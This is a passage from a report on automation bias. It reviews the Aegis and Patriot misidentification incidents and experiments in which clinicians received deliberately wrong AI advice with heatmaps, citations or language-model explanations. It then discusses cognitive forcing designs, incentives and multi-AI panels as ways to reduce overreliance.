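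The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. But an operator reported a military code, and other crew members then told the captain that the aircraft was descending. Fogarty's report suggested that stress and "scenario fulfillment" had led them to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected, which is close to what psychologists call confirmation bias. The display may have made it easier to get the altitude wrong, because it gave altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive readings themselves.

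Nancy Roberts and Kristen Dotterway proposed a less psychological cause in 1995. They argued that the system had given the airliner's original track number to a different aircraft, which really was descending. Someone who looked up the old number would then have read a correct figure for the wrong plane.

On either account, correct data on a screen did not ensure that the captain got a correct picture. That is a warning for designers who assume that a faithful explanation will be enough, especially when one person reads the screen and another decides. The case says little about how people read an AI's reasons, though, because Aegis gave none. An altitude is a fact about the aircraft, not an account of why software reached a conclusion. Nor did the crew defer too much to a machine, since they would have done better to believe its data. (A later section describes a display that the navy developed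 after the disaster.)

### The Patriot batteries

In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries made almost the opposite mistake. In March, one of them shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses army and navy air defence incidents as one of its three case studies of automation bias.

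The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The board concluded that the system's criteria for such missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's friendly identification signal had probably failed. It also criticised the crew's training, which had not prepared them to recognise false alarms.

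*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* calls this kind of software brittle, because its designers can't allow for every condition and it may mislead people in conditions the designers left out. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. Such procedures suit a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks amid about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

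With so few real missiles, even very accurate software would have raised mostly false alarms. To use invented error rates, if it had recognised all nine attacks and mistaken only one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised 9 true alarms and 41 false ones, so just 18% of its alarms would have been right. An operator who knew only that the software was "99.9% accurate" would not have known how doubtful each alarm was.

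The outcome alone can't establish that the crew was biased. They believed a missile might be about to hit them, had a minute to respond, and were doing what the army had taught them. As Wood and Rebera point out, including a human in a decision doesn't guarantee that the human can intervene. The incidents are better evidence about training and procedure than about how operators think.

They also leave open whether an explanation would have saved the Tornado, because the system didn't offer one in the modern sense. An on-screen explanation such as "classified as an anti-radiation missile because its speed and flight path match and it sends no friendly signal" would have accurately described the software's criteria, but it might have made the crew more willing to fire. It would have been more useful to tell them that friendly aircraft returning to land could match the same criteria, and that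 a missing signal might only mean a broken transmitter.

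## Doctors given wrong advice with explanations

Most people in the earlier experiments were volunteers judging things like meals, mazes or hotel reviews. Doctors can check an AI's advice against their medical knowledge, and an explanation gives them more to check, so they may find it easier to reject bad advice. But experts may skim, as the experienced data scientists did in the study by Naqvi and colleagues. Several research teams have tested clinicians in their own field with advice that was wrong, usually on purpose.

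### Wrong advice about images

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an experiment, which Malcom and Smith describe in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients whose lungs had suddenly begun to fail, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

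Each clinician judged two cases alone and six with an AI's predictions. Three of those predictions came from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model. Clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time, and the table shows how much their accuracy changed with the AI's predictions.

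| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, heatmaps improved accuracy by about 2 points, which could easily be chance (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a 7.2-point improvement would have undone less than two thirds of the harm.

Clinicians should have been able to see the bias in the heatmaps, which for patients over 80 highlighted signs such as low bone density. These signs are evidence of age, not pneumonia. Fok and Weld think an explanation can sometimes expose this kind of visible flaw. But a heatmap only shows which areas of the X-ray influenced the model's output, without identifying the features it used there. The ribs lie over the lungs on a chest X-ray, so a clinician who expects pneumonia can mistake a coloured patch of rib for lung.

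These figures also give a rough estimate of how often a model can be biased before it lowers clinicians' accuracy overall. Without heatmaps, accuracy rose 2.9 points with the standard model and fell 11.3 points with the biased one. A system that behaved like the standard model for most patients and like the biased one for the rest would lower overall accuracy if it was biased for more than about 20% of patients (2.9/(2.9 + 11.3) = 0.20). With heatmaps, the limit would be about 33%, though the difference between the limits may be due to chance.

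Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, had 94 student and qualified radiographers use a much less accurate model, which was right on 12 of 21 X-ray examinations of arms and hands. Participants first judged each image without AI help, then saw a heatmap, and later the AI's diagnosis and confidence level. The feedback generally made them more accurate, but not when the AI was wrong.

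Heatmaps may add little even when the AI is good. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when a heatmap also showed which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

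### Following a bare suggestion

Radiologists followed wrong suggestions much more often in an experiment on mammograms. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories for how suspicious they look. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table averages the two columns before it, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions.

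| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who accepted every suggestion without looking at the image would have scored 70%. Only the very experienced group scored slightly higher than that.

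Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestions were right and 20% of the time when they were wrong. Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so we can't tell how much of that gap is harm from the wrong ones. If an inexperienced radiologist would have been right half the time alone, right suggestions would have raised her accuracy by 30 points and wrong ones would have lowered it by 30. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reports that the 11 inexperienced radiologists had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, so they may have had good reason to want help.

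The ten correct suggestions at the start also gave everyone some reason to trust the system. After ten successes in ten cases, the Laplace estimate from the section on misreading rules gives an accuracy of 11/12, or 92%, but the system's accuracy on the next 40 cases was only 70%. Like the students in Nourani's cooking experiment who saw the software's strengths first, the radiologists learned from misleadingly good early results. The experiment varied the suggestions but not the reasons for them, so it can't show whether explanations would have helped.

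Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, objects that no patient was at risk and that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make. The objection about error rates may be fair for mammography. But Sánchez also describes an independent check of a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals had been using. The model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were wrong, well above the 30% error rate that Sánchez objects to.

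An AI can also mislead doctors by failing to flag a problem. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader detected 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and its cases were chosen to include many AI errors, but it measured errors of omission, which explanations can't prevent.

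Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it came from an AI or a human expert.

### Dangerous doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Doctors resisted wrong advice much better in a simulation at Imperial College London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 intensive care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline (a drug that raises blood pressure), saw an AI's recommendation on a large screen, and could then change the doses.

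The researchers had invented the AI and its six recommendations. Four were safe, including the first, and two were unsafe because they gave far too much or far too little of one or both drugs. One unsafe recommendation sharply increased noradrenaline for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Each recommendation came with four explanations: the predicted benefit of its doses over the alternatives, the predicted effect of the change on the patient's risk of death, the five most important inputs, and the three past cases that had influenced the AI most. These explanations could be plausible but not faithful, because there was no actual model for them to describe.

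The researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The doctors said they would stop it in 83% of the 76 unsafe cases and 29% of the 152 safe ones, so they would have let through about 13 unsafe recommendations and stopped about 44 safe ones. Stopping safe recommendations might have done little harm, since nobody knows the ideal doses in sepsis and the doctors' own first choices varied widely.

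The paper's summary gives a more reassuring figure, that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice. That includes doctors who didn't stop the advice but asked for the opinion of a senior colleague, who would probably have stopped it. The 29% for safe advice leaves out requests for help, so the two figures aren't comparable. Doctors asked for help in 36% of safe cases, so the same method would put the figure for safe advice between 36% and 65%. They had also asked for help in 40% of cases before seeing any recommendation, and unsafe advice raised this to 57%, so some of the requests included in the 92% probably had nothing to do with the AI.

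Recommendations still influenced the doctors who refused them. Festor and colleagues also measured the weight of advice, which is how far doctors moved from their first choice towards the recommendation, as a fraction of the gap between them. They found no significant difference between safe and unsafe recommendations. But the same weight changes the dose more when the advice is extreme. Suppose a doctor first chooses 0.10 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute, and always moves a fifth of the way towards the advice. If the AI recommends 0.15, she ends at 0.11. If it recommends 0.50, she ends at 0.18. In the experiment, noradrenaline doses shifted by an average of 0.01 after safe advice and 0.08 after unsafe advice. This looks like anchoring, though doctors who didn't ask for help seemed to be less affected.

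The simulation also tested pressure from a colleague. In one unsafe case for each doctor, the nurse followed a script and argued up to three times against the doctor's decision on whether to stop the AI. Only two of the 38 doctors changed their minds. Both were junior doctors who had meant to stop the unsafe advice but then let it through.

### What the doctors looked at

Some of the doctors wore eye-tracking glasses so the researchers could see whether they used the explanations to catch the unsafe advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for the 19 doctors whose eye tracking worked. The table gives the average number of fixations, which are moments when the gaze rests on one spot.

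| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI screen as a whole | 704 | 962 | 37% (p = 0.002) |
| Explanations | 75 | 94 | 25% (not significant) |

Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not appear to protect the doctors from unsafe advice. But they calculated that 19 doctors were too few to detect a difference in attention to the explanations. A 25% increase is not much smaller than 37%, so the doctors may have turned to the explanations when something looked wrong. Gaze is also an unreliable measure of thought, because a doctor might see at a glance that an explanation is absurd, or stare at it without understanding it.

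After unsafe advice, doctors did not look significantly more at the patient's chart or monitor either. They may not have needed to, because they had just examined the patient and chosen a dose, and an experienced doctor doesn't have to investigate the reasons behind advice to raise blood pressure that is already too high.

The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not match how much they looked at them. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the explanations in general at 3.2 but the past cases at 1.4. Yet they looked at the past cases about six times as often as their size on the screen would predict, a higher ratio than for any of the other three types of explanation. The past cases may have taken longer to read. A hospital that chose explanations by asking its doctors would have dropped the type they looked at most for its size, without learning which type helped.

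No group of doctors received the same advice without explanations, so the 83% isn't evidence that explanations helped or that they failed. The doctors also had no deadline and no other patients waiting, and they took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient.

### Written advice from language models

A language model can give a fluent argument for its diagnosis, so doctors may need to know how such models fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi led it, according to the trial registry MedPath. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious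 errors into three of the six recommendations.

The doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. These averages cover all six cases, but only three had errors. If the errors didn't affect the other three, they lowered scores by an average of about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

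The course may still have helped. As Sánchez points out, every doctor in the trial had taken it, so untrained doctors might have done worse. The trial also compared good advice with bad, as the mammography experiment did, so the gap includes any benefit from the good advice.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied a different safeguard, citations that let doctors check the answer. In the study, 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone, then saw an answer from a system called CORA with passages from guidelines and a textbook. After judging whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they could change their own. The session was expected to take 20 to 30 minutes, so the doctors spent perhaps one or two minutes on each question.

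Doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The next table covers the cases in which only the doctor or only CORA was right at first.

| | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

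When a cited passage seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that doctors often couldn't tell whether a passage established the answer or was only about the right disease. A citation makes advice easy to verify only if the reader can see what the passage proves.

There were only 23 cases, and the researchers didn't control which citations seemed convincing. A doctor who was already unsure of her answer may have been more likely both to accept the passage and to switch, in which case the passage may not have caused the switch.

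The same table also shows that trusting the supported answers was sensible. Among these disagreements, CORA was right 121 times and wrong 23 times when a passage seemed supportive. By the strategy standard of Fok and Weld, a doctor with no better way to choose should have switched every time. Even without a supportive passage, CORA was right 50 times and wrong 25 times, but doctors switched in only a third of the cases where it was right. Overall, they rejected right advice 61 times and accepted wrong advice 17 times, so underreliance lowered their scores more than overreliance did. CORA alone answered about 87.5% correctly, and the doctors would have scored higher by accepting all of its advice.

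The third trial tested advice given during consultations. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients with deliberately difficult conditions. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons. After each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among them about 75% of the time with the assistant and 62% without it.

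The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations in which doctors could see it, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of these (56.9%). Much of this agreement was coincidence rather than overreliance, because doctors and software tend to make similar mistakes on difficult cases. In the other 120 consultations, the assistant ran without showing doctors its suggestion. It was wrong in 47 of them, and doctors still made the same mistake in 19 (40.4%). The remaining gap of about 17 points could also be chance (95% interval −2.7 to 36.8).

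The doctors had no deadline, and consultations took longer with the assistant (364 seconds on average, compared with 329 without it). At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. The assistant ran on versions of GPT-4o, and CORA ran on the open model Llama-4 Scout. Both models are well behind today's best. Newer models should give wrong advice less often, but these results can't show whether doctors will catch the wrong advice that newer models still give.

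Two smaller studies also raise concerns. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who received a misleading answer often kept a wrong diagnosis or did worse, and showing them the model's reasoning afterwards did not reduce the effect. The estimates are too imprecise to show how large the effect was. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested trainee doctors on breast images. Even when they classified an image correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the estimate 19.4% of the time. A hospital that tested only whether its doctors classified images correctly would have missed these changes.

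### Why some doctors resisted and others didn't

The doctors at Imperial rejected most of the dangerous advice, while the radiologists followed most of the wrong suggestions. The studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but three of the differences probably matter.

One difference is how obvious the mistake was. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made doctors seem better at stopping bad advice than they would be in practice. An intensive care doctor can reject such a dose using what she already knows. But pneumonia is a believable diagnosis in an 83-year-old who can't breathe, so the clinicians in Michigan had no reason to doubt it unless they understood the heatmap. On the ward, a false sepsis alarm for a man with high lactate and a fast heart rate is much more like the pneumonia case.

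Another difference is that the doctors at Imperial decided on a dose before they saw the AI's, whereas the radiologists saw the AI's suggestion as they read the image. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes a study in which both laypeople and doctors deferred more to the AI when its recommendation came first. Among doctors, the effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first.

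Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice isn't enough, because the dermatology doctors did so and still gave up right answers for wrong ones with convincing citations. The order may matter less when the advice is good. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared ways of using AI in diagnosis in a 2026 trial with 70 clinicians. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

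Experience seems to help in some studies but not others. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, and in Rosbach and colleagues' pathology study, experienced experts relied less on the AI. At Imperial, junior and senior doctors stopped unsafe advice at similar rates, but the juniors asked for a second opinion far more often (70% against 28%). Asking for a second opinion is a good defence only if someone is available to give it, and at night the doctor on the ward may have to wake a consultant.

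The Columbia study is the only one here that directly compared doctors with laypeople. It found that doctors tended to use an explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople and less experienced clinicians were more likely to simply adopt it. Expertise therefore appears to help people use explanations, but it doesn't reliably stop them from accepting a believable mistake.

### Experts, explanations, high stakes and a deadline

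None of these experiments reproduces all the conditions on a ward, where a trained doctor reads an explanation with a patient's life at risk and two minutes to decide.

| Study | How often the advice was wrong | Did doctors judge first? | Same advice with and without reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Biased in 3 of 6 cases | No | Yes |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 | No | No |
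| Festor and colleagues | 2 of 6 | Yes | No |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6, for half the doctors | Their choice | No |
| Chanda and colleagues | About 1 in 8 | Yes | No |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 51 of 140 | No | No |

Only the Michigan experiment can isolate the effect of the explanations on clinicians who received wrong advice, and it didn't test time pressure. The study in Pakistan had a 75-minute limit, but that allowed more than twelve minutes per case. The pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues comes closest to combining experts, explanations and a short deadline, but all participants saw the explanations, and no patient depended on their answers. Patients and mannequins in a simulation can make the stakes feel more real, but doctors still know that their mistakes won't kill anyone.

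The wider literature is also limited. The 2026 review of explanations in medical imaging rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) notes that research on doctors using language models has mostly measured whether the diagnoses are correct and neglected how explanations affect doctors' decisions.

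A hospital could run the missing experiment in a simulation suite like Imperial's by giving every doctor two minutes and showing explanations to only half of them, but it would need many doctors. Suppose explanations raised the share of unsafe recommendations that hurried doctors stopped from 73% to 83%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase, the researchers would need about 265 unsafe recommendations in each group. If each doctor saw two, the experiment would need about 265 doctors in total, seven times as many as Imperial recruited.

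## Making users think before they accept advice

The intensive care doctors at Imperial chose a dose before they saw the AI's, which may be one reason they stopped most of the dangerous recommendations. Choosing first is an example of cognitive forcing, a step in the interface or procedure that makes users think before they can accept advice. Designers can build such a step into the software.

The idea comes from medicine, where Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, wrote about cognitive forcing strategies in 2003. Doctors often misdiagnose patients because they put the evidence together badly, not because they lack knowledge. They can be taught about biases, but they then have to remember the lesson even when they are tired. A forcing step comes at the moment of decision. For example, a checklist reminds the doctor of causes she may have forgotten, and a diagnostic time-out makes the team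 stop and ask what else the illness could be. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites evidence that such steps improve diagnosis more than teaching does.

Designers of AI tools have adapted the idea in four main ways.

| Form | What happens, in order | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Decide first | The user answers, sees the advice and its explanation, then keeps or changes the answer | The doctor enters "treat", "test" or "let him sleep" before the screen shows the 30% |
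| Wait | The user studies the case, the advice appears after a delay, and the user answers | The 30% and the reasons appear half a minute after the man's readings |
| On demand | The user studies the case and sees the advice only after asking for it | The doctor presses a button to see the 30% and the reasons |
| Partial explanation | The user sees the advice with part of its explanation and works out the rest | The screen names lactate, and the doctor looks for whatever else raised the estimate |

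An alarm makes the first three harder to use, because a doctor who hears it already knows that the software estimates the risk at 20% or more. The screen can then hide only the exact figure and the reasons.

Forcing users to think first might work because accepting advice is attractive partly for the effort it saves (see the section on overreliance). A doctor who has already worked out her own answer has little effort left to save, so she may as well compare it with the advice.

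### Swapping ingredients

Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three forms with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time and suggested replacing a different one the rest of the time.

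Two ordinary designs immediately showed the AI's suggestion, the ingredients it had recognised, and the carbohydrate and flavour scores of four possible replacements. One of them also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. Three forcing designs withheld the same information until participants clicked a button, gave their own answer, or waited 30 seconds. A sixth design had no AI. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient to remove.

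| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake when the AI was wrong | | 27% | 26% |

Forcing users to think before they accepted the AI's advice cut overreliance by 16 percentage points and more than tripled correct answers on questions where the AI was wrong. These users still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

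Forcing made no significant difference to accuracy over all the questions. The AI's advice was wrong on a quarter of them, so the 19-point gain on those questions alone would have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points, but it rose by only 1. The averages therefore imply that people with forcing did worse when the AI was right, answering about 67% of those questions correctly instead of 72%. On those figures, forcing raises accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time (0.05/(0.05 + 0.19) = 0.21). The 5-point loss is uncertain, and a hospital might accept it anyway if the mistakes that forcing prevents are more dangerous than the ones it causes.

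### Disliking the designs that work

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). On average, they also trusted the AI and liked the system slightly less with forcing, but these differences were not significant.

The evidence that people dislike the designs that help them comes mainly from correlations. When the AI was wrong, people did best with designs that they trusted less, liked less and found more difficult. Buçinca and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between effectiveness and acceptability. But people who catch an AI's mistakes have good reason to trust it less, which may partly explain the low ratings.

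Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, found a similar mismatch with a newer kind of tool. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing before deciding whether the AI's draft was ready. Asking people what the plan assumed reduced overreliance the most, and it did not add to their mental load. But in a separate study, 12 people tried both that question and one about what would change if a step were different, and they thought the second was more helpful. Asking both questions may have been no better than asking one, or even worse, so a hospital shouldn't assume that two forcing steps will prevent more mistakes than one.

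### People who enjoy effortful thinking

Need for cognition is a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys thinking hard. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split participants into two groups at the middle score.

| When the AI was wrong | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|
| High need for cognition: accepted its answer | 77% | 57% |
| High need for cognition: identified the right ingredient | 8% | 29% |
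| Low need for cognition: accepted its answer | 50% | 37% (not significant) |
| Low need for cognition: identified the right ingredient | 9% | 26% |

The high group also got significantly better at choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement (from 2% to 11%), while the low group's improvement (from 3% to 6%) could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly helped the people who already did better at the task, and might widen the gap between the groups. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because they report no test of whether the two groups' gains differed, and both groups became much better at spotting the right ingredient.

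People with a high need for cognition gained most, but they also trusted the AI less and liked the system less with forcing. Other people's ratings did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that designers may therefore be able to use stricter steps with people who don't enjoy mental effort.

Later findings are inconclusive. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgments of violence risk, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, had 288 people judge loan applications and found no significant difference in accuracy or mental load between those with a high and a low need for cognition. They didn't use forcing, so their result concerns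 only whether the trait matters when people use AI in general.

### Slower software and missing pieces

A delay might help because people think while they wait. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) varied how fast an algorithm answered in simple visual recognition tasks. When the answers came more slowly, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones "somewhat less". In interviews, participants said they used the time to think about how they and the algorithm had each reached an estimate.

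But people trust an algorithm less when it takes longer to respond, as Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) found in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*. According to Maastricht University's *A system's response time and its psychological consequences*, the evidence comes from nine studies with 1,928 participants, on subjects such as sports results and sales. Lower trust can't fully explain what Park and colleagues found, because it would also have made people follow the good algorithms less. Still, a hospital that delays showing the reasons for an alarm should tell staff that the delay is deliberate, or they may think the software is poor.

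The evidence for leaving out part of an explanation is less encouraging. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments in which people saw an AI's suggestion with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more.

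The results probably depend on the task. A proposed path is quick to check, like the highlighted line in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, so hiding part of it removes useful information. A partial explanation might work better where the full one persuades people without letting them check anything, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Paying people to decide for themselves

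Forcing steps leave the user's incentives as they were. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that ordinary incentives lead even a perfectly rational person to overrely. Let *P* be the chance that the person would be right alone and *A* the chance that the AI is right. A right answer earns *g*, a wrong one loses *b*, and working alone costs effort worth *e*. The person does best by accepting the advice when

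*A* ≥ *P* − *e*/(*g* + *b*)

Suppose the doctor would be right 85% of the time on her own and the software is right 80% of the time. She values a right answer at 10, a wrong one at −10, and the effort of deciding for herself at −2. She will accept any advice that is at least 75% reliable (0.85 − 2/20), including the software's, although her own judgment is better. A bonus of *e*/*P*, or about 2.35, for each right answer she reaches alone would offset the effort.

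To test the idea, the researchers gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose to solve the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had solved the image themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had solved the image themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

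| | No bonus | Bonus always | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice where people are usually better | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Correct there | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Accepted advice where the AI is usually better | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| Correct there | 81% | 84% | 87% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people accept much less advice. Accuracy still rose on the images where the AI was usually better, although Holstein and colleagues warn of underreliance there. One reason for the rise is that many people chose to "solve" an image and then gave the AI's answer. The group with the constant bonus did this in 45% of cases, compared with 17% without a bonus. In some of these cases people must have honestly agreed with the AI, but several participants admitted doing it for the money.

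The gain in overall accuracy is doubtful. The paper reports it as statistically significant, but it is only 0.09 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance using an ordinary test with 60 people per group. The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images finished gives about 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. On a ward with a queue of patients, that would be worse unless mistakes did more harm than delays.

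### Advisers who disagree

People also tend to follow a majority, even a mistaken one. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied whether this happens when the majority is made up of AIs. In the main experiment, 260 people predicted someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a person would want a second date. They answered first, then read advice with written explanations from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time. The table covers cases with three AIs where the person's first answer differed from the majority's.

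| | All three AIs agreed | One AI dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer against a wrong majority (income / reoffending / dating) | 21% / 42% / 32% | 60% / 75% / 65% |
| Switched to a right majority (income / reoffending / dating) | 90% / 54% / 59% | 46% / 31% / 37% |

A single dissenter made people much more willing to keep their own answer, whether it was right or wrong. In these cases of disagreement, people's final answers were no more accurate with a dissenter than without, and were significantly less accurate on income.

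It is also unclear whether people were conforming irrationally. If three AIs each have a 70% chance of being right and make unrelated mistakes, they will be right 93% of the time when they all agree, but the majority will be right only 70% of the time when they split two to one. People should therefore follow a split panel less than a unanimous one, because its majority is no more reliable than a single AI. Real AIs share many of their mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than in this example, but it still makes their answer more likely to be right.

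The disagreements in Tsuchiya and Baba's study arose naturally, presumably on harder cases, so the results don't show what would happen if designers told one AI to argue against the others every time. Panels of three AIs led to better decisions than a single AI on the income and dating tasks, but panels of five did not. When five AIs split three to two, the advice brought no significant improvement and people became less confident. A doctor with two minutes to decide would also have to read several explanations instead of one.

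### What the extra seconds buy

Nearly all these methods take time, which is the main objection to using them in an emergency. A 30-second wait uses a quarter of the doctor's two minutes, and would have used half of the minute the Patriot crew had before they fired on the Tornado.

The price of preventing one mistake is

extra time per case / (share of cases where the AI is wrong × fall in overreliance)

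Buçinca and colleagues found a 16-point fall in acceptance of wrong advice. If a 30-second wait has the same effect and the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, the wait adds 30/(0.25 × 0.16) = 750 seconds, or 12.5 minutes, for each piece of wrong advice that people no longer accept. This is a rough figure, because the 16 points are an average over three designs and people would have spent some of the 30 seconds thinking anyway. In the alien experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, deciding first under time pressure took 14 seconds longer per case and was associated with 15 points less overreliance, which works out to about four minutes of extra time per mistake avoided.

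Twelve minutes of waiting is worthwhile if it prevents a needless operation. But the average doesn't show whether a particular patient can spare half a minute, which is what matters in an emergency. A patient with suspected sepsis usually can, but one in cardiac arrest can't, and neither can a crew with a missile seconds away.

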